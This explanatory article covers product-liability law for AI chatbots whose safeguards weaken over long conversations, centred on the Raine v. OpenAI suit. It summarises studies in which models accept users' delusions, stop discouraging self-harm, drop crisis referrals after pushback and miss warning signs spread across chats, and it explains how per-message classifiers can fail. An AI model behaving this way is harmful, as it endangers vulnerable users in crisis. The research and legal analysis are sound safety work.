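# Design-defect liability for AI products whose safeguards are known to weaken in long use

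## Chatbot safeguards and the law of defective products

Design-defect liability is a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a product's design, rather than by an error in manufacturing a particular unit. American courts developed the doctrine during the twentieth century for goods such as cars, tools and drugs. Plaintiffs now bring design-defect claims against developers of AI chatbots, which use large language models to converse with people. One such dispute concerns safeguards that weaken in long use, a problem that a developer has described publicly.

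On 26 August 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement about users in mental distress. The company wrote that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that some of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. It gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT might at first respond properly by suggesting a suicide hotline, but much later in the conversation it might give an answer that its safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI added that it was strengthening these protections and researching how to make them hold across several separate conversations.

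On the same day, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025, at age 16, after talking with ChatGPT for months. They filed in the California Superior Court in San Francisco, and their claims included wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* (2025) reports that a spokesperson repeated the remark about degradation to reporters a day later. OpenAI contests the suit, arguing in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT did not cause the death and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

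The statement and the lawsuit raise the broader question of whether a developer is liable for defective design if it knows that its product's safeguards weaken in long use and keeps selling it. Some lawyers say yes. Others argue that a chatbot's answers are speech, or a service, and that product liability law therefore does not apply to them. Still others would hold developers responsible on other grounds, such as ordinary negligence or a new statute.

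OpenAI admitted less than the headlines suggested. It did not say how often its safeguards fail, how long a conversation must run before they weaken, or which models are affected. The phrase "We have learned over time" implies that OpenAI knew of the problem before it published the post, but does not establish whether it knew before Adam Raine died, four months earlier.

### How developers build the safeguards

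A language model produces text one fragment at a time, each chosen according to probabilities the model computes from the text before it. After its initial training on an enormous body of writing, a model may continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one, so developers train it further. People or other models rate sample answers, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models this way to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language.

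Safety training changes how likely a chatbot is to give a particular answer, but it does not install a rule, and no engineer can point to a line of code that forbids that answer. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that nobody knows at a precise level why such a system chooses certain words over others. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes this remark as a reason chatbots may fit awkwardly into the usual design-defect analysis.

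Classifiers are programs, separate from the model, that score a message or an answer for some kind of danger and block it when the score passes a threshold. OpenAI said that it blocks answers this way, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. Lowering the threshold stops more dangerous answers but also blocks novelists and worried parents. OpenAI acknowledged misses and attributed them mostly to classifiers rating content as less severe than it was. A classifier that scores each answer alone works the same way at the five-hundredth message as at the first, but it cannot detect a danger that shows only across many messages. OpenAI did not disclose how much of a conversation its classifiers process.

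ChatGPT refers users in crisis to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain, and a directory of helplines elsewhere. OpenAI explained that this logic "is built into model behavior", so the referral depends on the same training that may degrade and is not a separate protection. The company's example of degradation is ChatGPT ceasing to make the referral. During very long sessions, ChatGPT also displays a suggestion to take a break.

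The last layer is human review. As of August 2025, OpenAI described it only for users who seemed to be planning to harm other people. A small team read those conversations and could ban the account or, if the threat was imminent and serious, go to the police. OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing the privacy of the conversations. That concern is real. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two users allege that OpenAI let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent.

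A suicidal person deep in a long conversation therefore had less protection than the number of layers OpenAI described suggests. That protection consisted of the classifiers, the suggestion to pause, and the model's training, which the referrals also depended on.

### Why a long conversation is a different condition of use

Each time a user sends a message to a chatbot, the software assembles one text from the developer's standing instructions, the earlier messages and answers, and the new message. The language model computes its answer from this text, called the context, because it does not retain the conversation between messages. The context window is the most text the model can process at once. When a conversation outgrows it, the software has to drop or condense the older parts. Many chatbots also have a memory feature, which stores notes or passages from past conversations and inserts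 them into new ones.

The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so "degrade" is a slightly misleading word for what happens to its safeguards. The model is the same at message 500 as at message 1, but its input now holds hundreds of earlier turns, including its own answers, and no longer resembles the short exchanges in which the safeguards work best.

Longer use can raise the danger in two ways. Safeguard degradation is a rise in the rate of unsafe answers as a conversation, or a series of conversations, grows longer. Accumulated exposure is the growing chance of at least one unsafe answer over many turns, even if the rate per turn stays the same. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving an unsafe answer on each turn, independent of the other turns, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is about 1% over ten turns and about 39% over 500. Heavy users face both problems,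 though OpenAI's statement concerned degradation.

Product law takes conditions of use into account. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a model jury instruction, jurors consider how safely a product performs when people use or misuse it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Asking a chatbot one dangerous question in a new chat does not show how it will respond late in a long one, just as testing a car's brakes only when they are cold does not show how they will perform on a long mountain descent. OpenAI would struggle to argue that very long sessions are unforeseeable, because it built a reminder for them.

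### Three kinds of defect and two kinds of liability

Courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a fault in a particular unit, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. *1202. Strict Liability* (California Civil Jury Instructions, 2003) describes such a unit as one that differs from the maker's design or from other units of the same line. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, shared by every unit. A warning defect is a lack of adequate instructions or notice of a risk, and lawyers call the resulting claim "failure to warn".

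The weakening of safeguards in long conversations is a little harder to classify than the bottle. OpenAI wrote that its systems had at times not behaved "as intended", and the California Supreme Court once described a manufacturing defect as a departure from the maker's intended result. But the weakness is in the model that OpenAI supplies to everyone, not in one family's faulty copy. The Raines' lawyers accordingly made design defect and failure to warn the first four claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, pleading each once in strict liability and once in negligence.

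Under strict liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product without proof that it was careless. The jury therefore looks at the product, not at whether the company took reasonable care, which is the question in a negligence claim. The California Supreme Court explained in 1963 that the purpose of strict liability is to make the manufacturers that put defective products on the market bear the cost of injuries, rather than injured people who are powerless to protect themselves. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability* (2023) reproduces that passage, along with a later court's caution that strict liability is not "absolute liability", meaning that a manufacturer does not insure its customers against every injury.

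Strict liability and negligence differ greatly for manufacturing defects, because under strict liability the maker is liable for a cracked bottle however careful its inspectors were. The difference is smaller for design defects. To decide whether a design is defective, a jury usually has to ask what better design the maker could have chosen, which is close to asking whether the maker chose reasonably. A California appeal court wrote in 1998 that in design cases "no practical difference exists" between the two theories. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, likewise say the design inquiry can resemble negligence.

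Strict liability still differs from negligence in one way: it ordinarily covers products and not services. A hospital that treats a patient with a faulty device is therefore liable only for its own carelessness. In its court filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", as National Law Review noted. If the courts agree, the Raines' strict liability claims are likely to fail, but their negligence claims may survive.

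A plaintiff suing in strict liability must prove that the defendant made or sold a product, that the product was defective, that the plaintiff suffered harm, and that the defect was a substantial factor in causing it. For negligence, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025), the plaintiff must show that the defendant was careless in designing or supplying the product and that this caused harm. Harm alone proves very little because, as Open Casebook's *Products Liability* points out, products that operate exactly as they should still injure people, and a driver can crash a perfectly sound car. In a suit over a death blamed on safeguard degradation, the family must connect the death to the chatbot's answers and those answers to the weakened safeguards, since a model might have given the same answers in the first minute of use.

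### State law, the Restatement and the two design tests

The United States has no national product liability code. Each state has its own law, made mostly by judges and partly by legislatures, and federal courts apply state law when they hear product cases between citizens of different states. Gabison and Xian therefore start their analysis from the Restatement. Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects online services from some suits over other people's content, is federal and applies in every state.

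The Restatement is a summary of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors. Its passages are not binding until a court adopts them, though courts often do. The current volume on products, *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, dates from 1998 and replaced a single section that had not distinguished the three kinds of defect. Courts have widely adopted the three categories but have been less willing to accept the volume's rule for design, under which a product is defective only if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe. CALI's casebook *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* attributes part of the controversy to the apparent burden on plaintiffs of proposing the alternative. Minnesota does not make a feasible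 alternative part of the plaintiff's basic case, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998). Lawsuits over the same chatbot and the same kind of death could therefore require different proof in different states.

Courts commonly use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which Californian courts call risk-benefit, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, judged against feasible alternatives. California allows a plaintiff to rely on either test, so a product that passes one can still be defective under the other.

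### What a court has decided when it lets a case proceed

A civil suit begins with a complaint, which contains untested allegations. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, called a demurrer in California state courts. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. If they would, the case moves to discovery, in which each side obtains documents and sworn testimony from the other. After discovery, the defendant may ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. A trial comes only after these stages, and an appeal may follow. Many suits settle along the way, which leaves their legal questions undecided.

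News reports often blur these stages. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let part of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed, a mother's suit over her son's death after he used the Character.AI chatbot. The court treated the chatbot as a product for claims based on specific design features. It did not decide whether the design was defective or whether the chatbot caused the death, because it had no evidence to weigh at that stage. Some rulings establish even less. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge in California let *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* go forward (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026), but the judge was deciding whether the federal court should stand aside for similar cases in state court.

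In March 2026, after hearing evidence from both sides, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* discusses the case. The verdict concerned social media, however, and rested on negligence.

The ChatGPT cases in California are not close to that point. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) followed a petition to coordinate eight suits, which means placing cases with common questions before one judge. By February 2026 the coordinated group numbered twelve, including the Raines' suit. In August the judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' choice of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's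 *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the developer responsible.

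## What is known about safeguards weakening in long conversations

OpenAI's August 2025 statement gave no figures for how far its safeguards weaken in long conversations, so the families suing the company need other evidence of this. Researchers have published a good deal on the subject since then, mostly in 2026. They have found that a long conversation can make one chatbot's answers more dangerous and another's safer.

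### A constant risk and a rising risk

Suppose a chatbot responds safely to risky messages 99% of the time, and that this rate never changes. The chance that 100 such responses are all safe is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the rate is 99.9%, the chance is about 90%. In both cases, the chance of at least one unsafe response grows through accumulated exposure, even though the safeguards have not weakened.

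If safeguards degrade, the chance of an unsafe answer might climb steadily from 0.1% on the first risky turn to 1% on the hundredth. The chance of 100 safe answers would then be about 58%, compared with about 90% if the risk stayed at 0.1%. Researchers cannot tell the two cases apart from a single transcript, because a dangerous answer at turn 90 looks the same in both. They have to run many conversations and compare failure rates at different lengths.

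These calculations assume that turns are independent. Real failures probably cluster, because an unsafe answer becomes part of the text the model uses to generate its next one. At the same average failure rate, clustering means that more conversations contain no unsafe answers and a few contain many.

The difference between a constant and a rising risk of failure per turn matters to a court. If the risk is constant, the chatbot is as safe at turn 500 as at turn 1, and the parties will argue over whether its ordinary failure rate is acceptable in a product people use for hours. If the risk rises, the plaintiff can compare the product's performance in long conversations with its better performance in short ones. Safety tests that used single questions would help the developer less, because they would miss the problem. Proof of causation also changes, because the weakening accounts only for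 failures above the short-conversation rate.

Answers late in a conversation can also be worse because the user's messages get harder to handle, even if the safeguards have not weakened. People may disclose more, or ask for more, as a conversation goes on. The most useful experiments therefore keep the final message the same and vary only what comes before it.

### Experiments that vary only the earlier conversation

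*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models' answers changed with the length of the preceding conversation. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT. The team then gave the transcript to the five models as if it were their own past conversation. Each model answered the same 12 test messages, on subjects such as stopping psychiatric medication or cutting off family, with no history, after 50 turns and after all 116. Human raters, who did not know which model had produced an answer, scored it from 0 to 3 for risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion or advising the user to act on it.

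The average risk score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Its score for protective behaviours, such as questioning a delusion or suggesting outside help, fell from 0.71 to 0.15. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 for risk with no history, so it had less room to get worse. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant gave more protective answers as the history grew.

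GPT-4o's result bears most directly on the lawsuits because, as Nicholls and colleagues note, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model during a period when the chatbot allegedly contributed to several suicides. But they tested the original version from May 2024, and OpenAI later released versions that flattered users more. The experiment also used only one transcript, with one answer per model for each message at each conversation length. It did not include a long but harmless conversation for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of 116 turns of conversation from the effect of the shared delusion in them.

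Real conversations give a similar but weaker result. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They gave newer models these transcripts up to a particular user message, and another model scored the replies. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases. The failure rate rose to 41.1% when the model was given 350 more of the earlier messages.

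Taken at face value, these figures mean that about 27% of the failures at the greater length would not have occurred at the shorter one. This estimate is uncertain because the self-harm passages came from only six people and the longer test could include only conversations with 350 earlier messages to add. Part of the rise may therefore reflect which conversations qualified.

Moore and colleagues also estimated changes in broader groups of behaviour, allowing for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. With each extra 100 messages, replies that discouraged harm became about 4 percentage points less common, delusional replies about 4 points more common, and claims of friendship, romance or a special bond about 6 points more common. They found no clear effect on replies that helped a user do harm, and in the shorter tests GPT-5.4 never helped with self-harm. The weakening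 they measured was thus mostly a loss of protective answers. OpenAI's statement had described something worse, an eventual answer that goes against the safeguards.

### Studies in which the user's messages change too

In most other studies, the user's messages become more alarming as the conversation proceeds. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early example, used scripts in which delusional ideas appear in turns 4 to 6 and harden in turns 7 to 9. This is realistic, but it makes the effect of length hard to separate from the effect of what the user writes.

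The same difficulty affects a study that scored risk turn by turn. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and an AI model playing users with conditions such as depression, psychosis or mania. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Average scores rose over the conversation, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. However, the simulated user had been told to provoke failures and ended the conversation once it judged that it had succeeded, which made a bad last turn more likely. No conversation ran beyond ten turns. Some conversations recovered after a bad answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, close to the lowest possible score, so its answers cannot have worsened meaningfully.

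Longer scripted conversations can also give a chatbot more chances to detect that something is wrong. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages over 30 days from a simulated user who was gradually becoming psychotic. Four psychology students rated whether each reply treated the situation as a possible mental health problem.

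Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did. So most of the models became more alert over the conversation, although the later messages also contained more obvious warning signs. Alertness did not always lead to protective advice. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the user as unwell by day 21 but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. DeepSeek-V3 mentioned professional help only once, on day 3.

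A safeguard can also fail very early in a conversation, when a user pushes back. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*). The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbots recommended help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, but they differed widely in how long they continued. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals. The average for Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.01, which means that Claude nearly always stopped after the first refusal.

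Newer versions persisted less than their predecessors in all five pairs that Nepal and colleagues could compare, and persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. A plaintiff could cite this finding to rebut a claim that each new model is safer, but it does not show that the newer models are more dangerous. Repeating a hotline number to someone who has refused it nine times may do little good, and the researchers say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. The Claude models stopped making referrals but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash made the most referrals but almost never asked about safety once the user had changed the subject.

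Teenagers' objections have a similar effect in simulations. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations, using variants of 106 scenarios for users aged 13 to 17. When the simulated teenager pushed back, the chatbots failed to keep to safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points. More than 80% of the chatbots showed this increase when they had no special instructions about teenage users.

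Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude's app and website with accounts representing teenagers. It found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. This seems to conflict with the study of scripted refusals, in which Claude models stopped making referrals almost at once. However, the two teams tested at different times, and the scripted study accessed the models directly, without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app. The teams may also have counted different behavior as holding firm, since a chatbot can keep asking about safety without repeating a referral.

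### Why earlier messages might weaken a safeguard

The best-supported explanation for why safeguards weaken is that earlier turns in a conversation influence later ones. Language models adapt their output to patterns in the text they are processing, which researchers call in-context learning. This usually helps, because it lets a chatbot pick up a user's vocabulary and purpose. But if the text contains hours of agreement that the user has discovered a hidden reality, the most likely continuation is more agreement. Models can also process far more text at once than they used to. The original ChatGPT could process about 3,000 words at a time, according to Nicholls and colleagues, while some recent models can process more than a million tokens (word fragments).

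Weilnhammer and colleagues tested this steering directly. They found the first seriously concerning answer in a conversation, replaced it with a safer one, and let the same chatbot continue. Its later answers were less concerning than in an unaltered copy of the conversation, and the difference lasted for the five further turns they measured. The difference was small, about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, but it shows that a chatbot's own earlier answer can affect how safely it responds later. A developer will point out that what the user writes also matters, since rewriting the user's message to be calmer made the next answer safer too.

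There is only weak evidence that safeguards weaken because chatbots grow more sycophantic as a conversation goes on. Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear, and training that rewards answers people like can produce it. Moore and colleagues found no clear effect of extra messages on sycophantic replies. Nicholls and colleagues scored praise separately from acceptance of the user's delusion, and GPT-4o's problem was much more acceptance than praise. A chatbot can accept a false and dangerous premise without flattering the user. A shared story and a sense of relationship seem to accumulate instead, so a developer that trained its model only to flatter less might not fix the problem.

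Warning signs may also be spread across messages or separate chats. A question that seems harmless by itself can mean something different after an earlier mention of suicide. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another, where the model might have no record of it. This is partly a problem of missing information, which training the model to resist pressure would not solve. The company's later tests indirectly support this explanation, because safe answers became more common when it gave the model notes from earlier chats.

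Classifiers and other filters could fail for a similar reason if they examine messages one at a time. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a cross-sector guide, reports that the major developers all have filters that respond to suicide-related words in a single turn. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had begun testing a system that could switch sensitive conversations to a more careful model "on a per-message basis" (quoted in Willison, 2025). His statement describes when the system acts, but not how much of the conversation it reads first. No public experiment has compared single-message filters with filters that read whole conversations in a deployed chatbot, so this explanation is plausible but largely untested.

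Changes made while a system is running can reduce at least some of these effects. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports experiments in which delusion-related language increased over repeated exchanges, but increased less when the system adjusted its replies to signs of the user's mental state.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

Two months after its statement about degradation, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reported on an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". It tested them on difficult long conversations that it had created from real-world scenarios and chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The accompanying chart covered requests for self-harm or suicide instructions. OpenAI wrote that the updated model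 was safer than before and that its safety held up better as conversations grew longer.

OpenAI's 95% result is strong for a hard test, but the company did not explain what the percentage measures. If it is the share of conversations without a failure, one difficult conversation in 20 had at least one. If it is the share of safe answers, and failures are independent, the chance of 20 safe answers in a row is only about 36%. OpenAI cautioned that error rates on its difficult tests do not represent ordinary use, so neither figure measures how often ChatGPT fails in practice.

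The post also gave scores by category, from automated tests that each covered more than 1,000 difficult conversations. These were not specifically tests of long conversations.

| Category | GPT-5 in August 2025 | GPT-5 after the October update |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

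The percentages are shares of answers that met OpenAI's own definition of good behaviour. Clinicians compared answers to 630 difficult self-harm conversations and found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. Any two clinicians reached the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time.

A more technical companion document, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), breaks down the self-harm results further. The share of acceptable answers rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for conversations about self-harm intent, and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for instructions. The addendum does not report test results by conversation length, though a court might expect to find them in a system card, which is a developer's safety report on a model.

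OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. The tests simulated high-risk situations in which an earlier part of the conversation changes the meaning of a later request. In tests of risks that emerge across separate chats, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others. OpenAI credited new training and "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to another. These summaries may bear on whether a safer design was available.

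OpenAI gave no absolute rates for any of these results, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. But the earlier rate of safe answers cannot have been above 67%, because an increase of half would then have taken it past 100%. So on these deliberately difficult tests, at least a third of the earlier answers were not the intended safe response. This does not contradict the 95% figure from October, because that test concerned requests for instructions, while the May tests required the model to connect a later request with something the user had written much earlier.

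Anthropic's *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, and the older Claude Opus 4.1 in 56%. The rates differ widely between models released within months of each other, but they do not show whether any model got worse as a conversation continued. Anthropic also inserted its newer models into real conversations that had already become worrying, to see whether the models would redirect them. *AI and Suicide Prevention* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that have publicly acknowledged difficulty keeping a chatbot safe throughout a conversation.

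### Tests of models and the product people use

Nearly all the independent researchers tested the models through an API, a connection for software developers. The ChatGPT app adds OpenAI's standing instructions, its classifiers and often a memory of past chats. These could make the product safer than the bare model, but memory could also carry a harmful conversation into the next one. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) is a rare direct comparison. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the ordinary ChatGPT interface, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

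When Moore and colleagues reran their transcripts through GPT-4o, which had produced most of the original replies, 50% of the new replies showed delusional behaviour, against 86% of the originals. The researchers expected a lower figure because they had selected harmful conversations. They also suggest that the original product may have included instructions or memories that their test lacked, in which case API tests like this one understate the danger.

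An even larger gap is that tests are much shorter than real use. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) limited simulated conversations to 20 turns, a typical choice, because most conversations in pilot tests had settled into a pattern by about 15. Adam Raine used ChatGPT for months. He died before OpenAI launched GPT-5, so neither the October 2025 nor the May 2026 improvements apply to the product he used. The best evidence on that product would be OpenAI's tests and conversation records from the time, which the plaintiffs can request in discovery.

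## The case that a known weakness is a design defect

The lawyers suing OpenAI argue most forcefully for design-defect liability. In October 2026, the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law announced three new lawsuits that it says show ChatGPT's design creates dependency in vulnerable users. In the announcement, its founder, Meetali Jain, accused OpenAI of "knowingly subjecting real people to the risk of physical and mental harm" (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The organisation and a frequent partner, the Social Media Victims Law Center, had earlier brought the *Garcia* suit against Character.AI on similar grounds.

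According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, courts ask whether a particular software feature works like a product component, a safety mechanism or a control system. A safeguard that weakens with use looks much like a faulty safety mechanism. Under this approach, plaintiffs can argue product liability without first proving that all software is a product. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides, also interprets *Garcia* as allowing a court to treat a chatbot as a product.

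### The argument from intended long use

Applied to long conversations, the argument goes like this:

1. The developer intends people to have long conversations with its chatbot, or can at least foresee that they will.
2. The safeguards weaken in those conversations because of the model itself, which is the same for every user.
3. The developer could have measured the weakening before it sold the product.
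4. A safer design was feasible.
5. The design is therefore defective.

The Raines' lawyers allege most parts of this argument in their amended complaint of autumn 2025 in *Raine v. OpenAI*, though none of the plaintiffs sets it out in quite this order.

The claim about long use is the easiest to support. The lawyers allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to prolong conversations, with what they call "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". They write that by March 2025 Adam Raine was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day. They overstate their case when they write that OpenAI has acknowledged long conversations as the way people actually use the product, because in the passage they quote, OpenAI describes short exchanges as the common ones. But they don't need that concession, since California law covers any reasonably foreseeable use.

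The claim that every user receives the same weakness needs a date, because OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model Adam used, several times between its launch in May 2024 and mid-2025. A plaintiff would have to show that the weakness was present in the version that gave the harmful answers.

The Raines' lawyers rely on two test scores to show that OpenAI could have measured the problem. They infer from the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with single prompts. GPT-4o scored 100% in the self-harm instructions category on that kind of test, but 73.5% when OpenAI tested it on multi-turn dialogues.

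The drop is large, but it doesn't measure safeguard degradation alone, because the two tests used different methods and the longer dialogues may also have contained harder requests. The figures are better evidence that a developer could have looked for the problem, since testing a model with several messages instead of one requires no new science. OpenAI published the second score four months after Adam died, and the figures don't show what it had measured before his death.

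For a safer design, the lawyers point to ChatGPT itself, which they say already refused some other kinds of request outright.

### The design choices in the Raine complaint

Four of the Raines' seven claims are for defective design and failure to warn. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and the injuries Adam suffered before he died, which his parents can pursue on his behalf in a survival action. The defendants include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the family accuses of personally rushing GPT-4o to market.

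Several of the alleged design choices concern the relationship between the chatbot and its user. OpenAI turned on GPT-4o's memory feature by default, and the lawyers allege that the model used the stored information to tailor its answers to appeal to Adam. They also object to its human-like manner, including phrases such as "I understand", and to its tendency to flatter and agree. They say these features worked together to replace Adam's family and friends with a confidant that was always available.

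The lawyers put more weight on changes to OpenAI's written rules for the model. Guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for certain content, including self-harm, with an answer such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which required the model to respond to mental health topics by making users feel heard, encouraging them to seek support and offering crisis resources. The model was also not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI left suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered them in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

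The family's lawyers describe this as the removal of a rule against any discussion of suicide, but the text they reproduce covered only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. That wording applies much more clearly to a request for instructions than to a teenager's remark that life seems meaningless. The February 2025 version also still said that the model must not encourage or enable self-harm. The change was real, but a jury may have to decide how much protection the old rule gave and how much of it was lost in the new version.

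The allegations about testing come largely from press reports and former employees. The lawyers write that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May, a day before a Google event. They allege that this squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into dangerous behaviour.

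### What OpenAI's systems allegedly recorded

The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. According to the lawyers, the memory feature had also recorded that Adam was 16, yet OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation.

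If discovery confirms these figures, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it had no means of noticing the danger. But it helps the company that its classifier gave the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, a self-harm risk score of 0%. The lawyers cite OpenAI's documentation as claiming up to 99.8% accuracy for the classifier, yet it missed the most dangerous item in the record, so OpenAI could not have relied on it alone to know when to act. The family answers that OpenAI could also analyse whole conversations, and that months of earlier messages made the meaning of the image plain.

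The lawyers argue that OpenAI had several alternative designs available. It could have kept the earlier refusal rule, or made ChatGPT automatically end conversations about suicide and direct the user to human help. They also propose notifying parents, verifying users' ages, and writing consistent safety instructions. Their main comparison is with copyright. ChatGPT would refuse to reproduce a whole book, they argue, so OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal. But a suicidal teenager might be worse off if the conversation simply stopped, so weighing the alternatives includes considering whether a firm refusal would suit that situation.

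### The small part that degradation plays in Raine

The Raines' lawsuit is closely linked to OpenAI's August 2025 admission, but its design-defect claim makes surprisingly little use of it. The lawyers list three defects: conflicting instructions that kept the model from recognising suicide planning, the lack of an automatic stop, and features that encourage dependency. Weakening safeguards are not on the list and come up in the strict liability claim only under consumer expectations, where the lawyers argue that a reasonable consumer would not expect safety features to "degrade" during normal use.

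The negligence claims rely more on the admission. The lawyers allege that OpenAI knew its safeguards degraded, kept marketing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, and told the model to stay in conversations about suicide. They call the combination a "foreseeable and deadly feedback loop", in which the instruction kept people like Adam talking and the safeguards became less reliable the longer they talked. This is probably the best version of the long-use argument in the case, because it connects a weakness OpenAI has admitted with a decision the company made.

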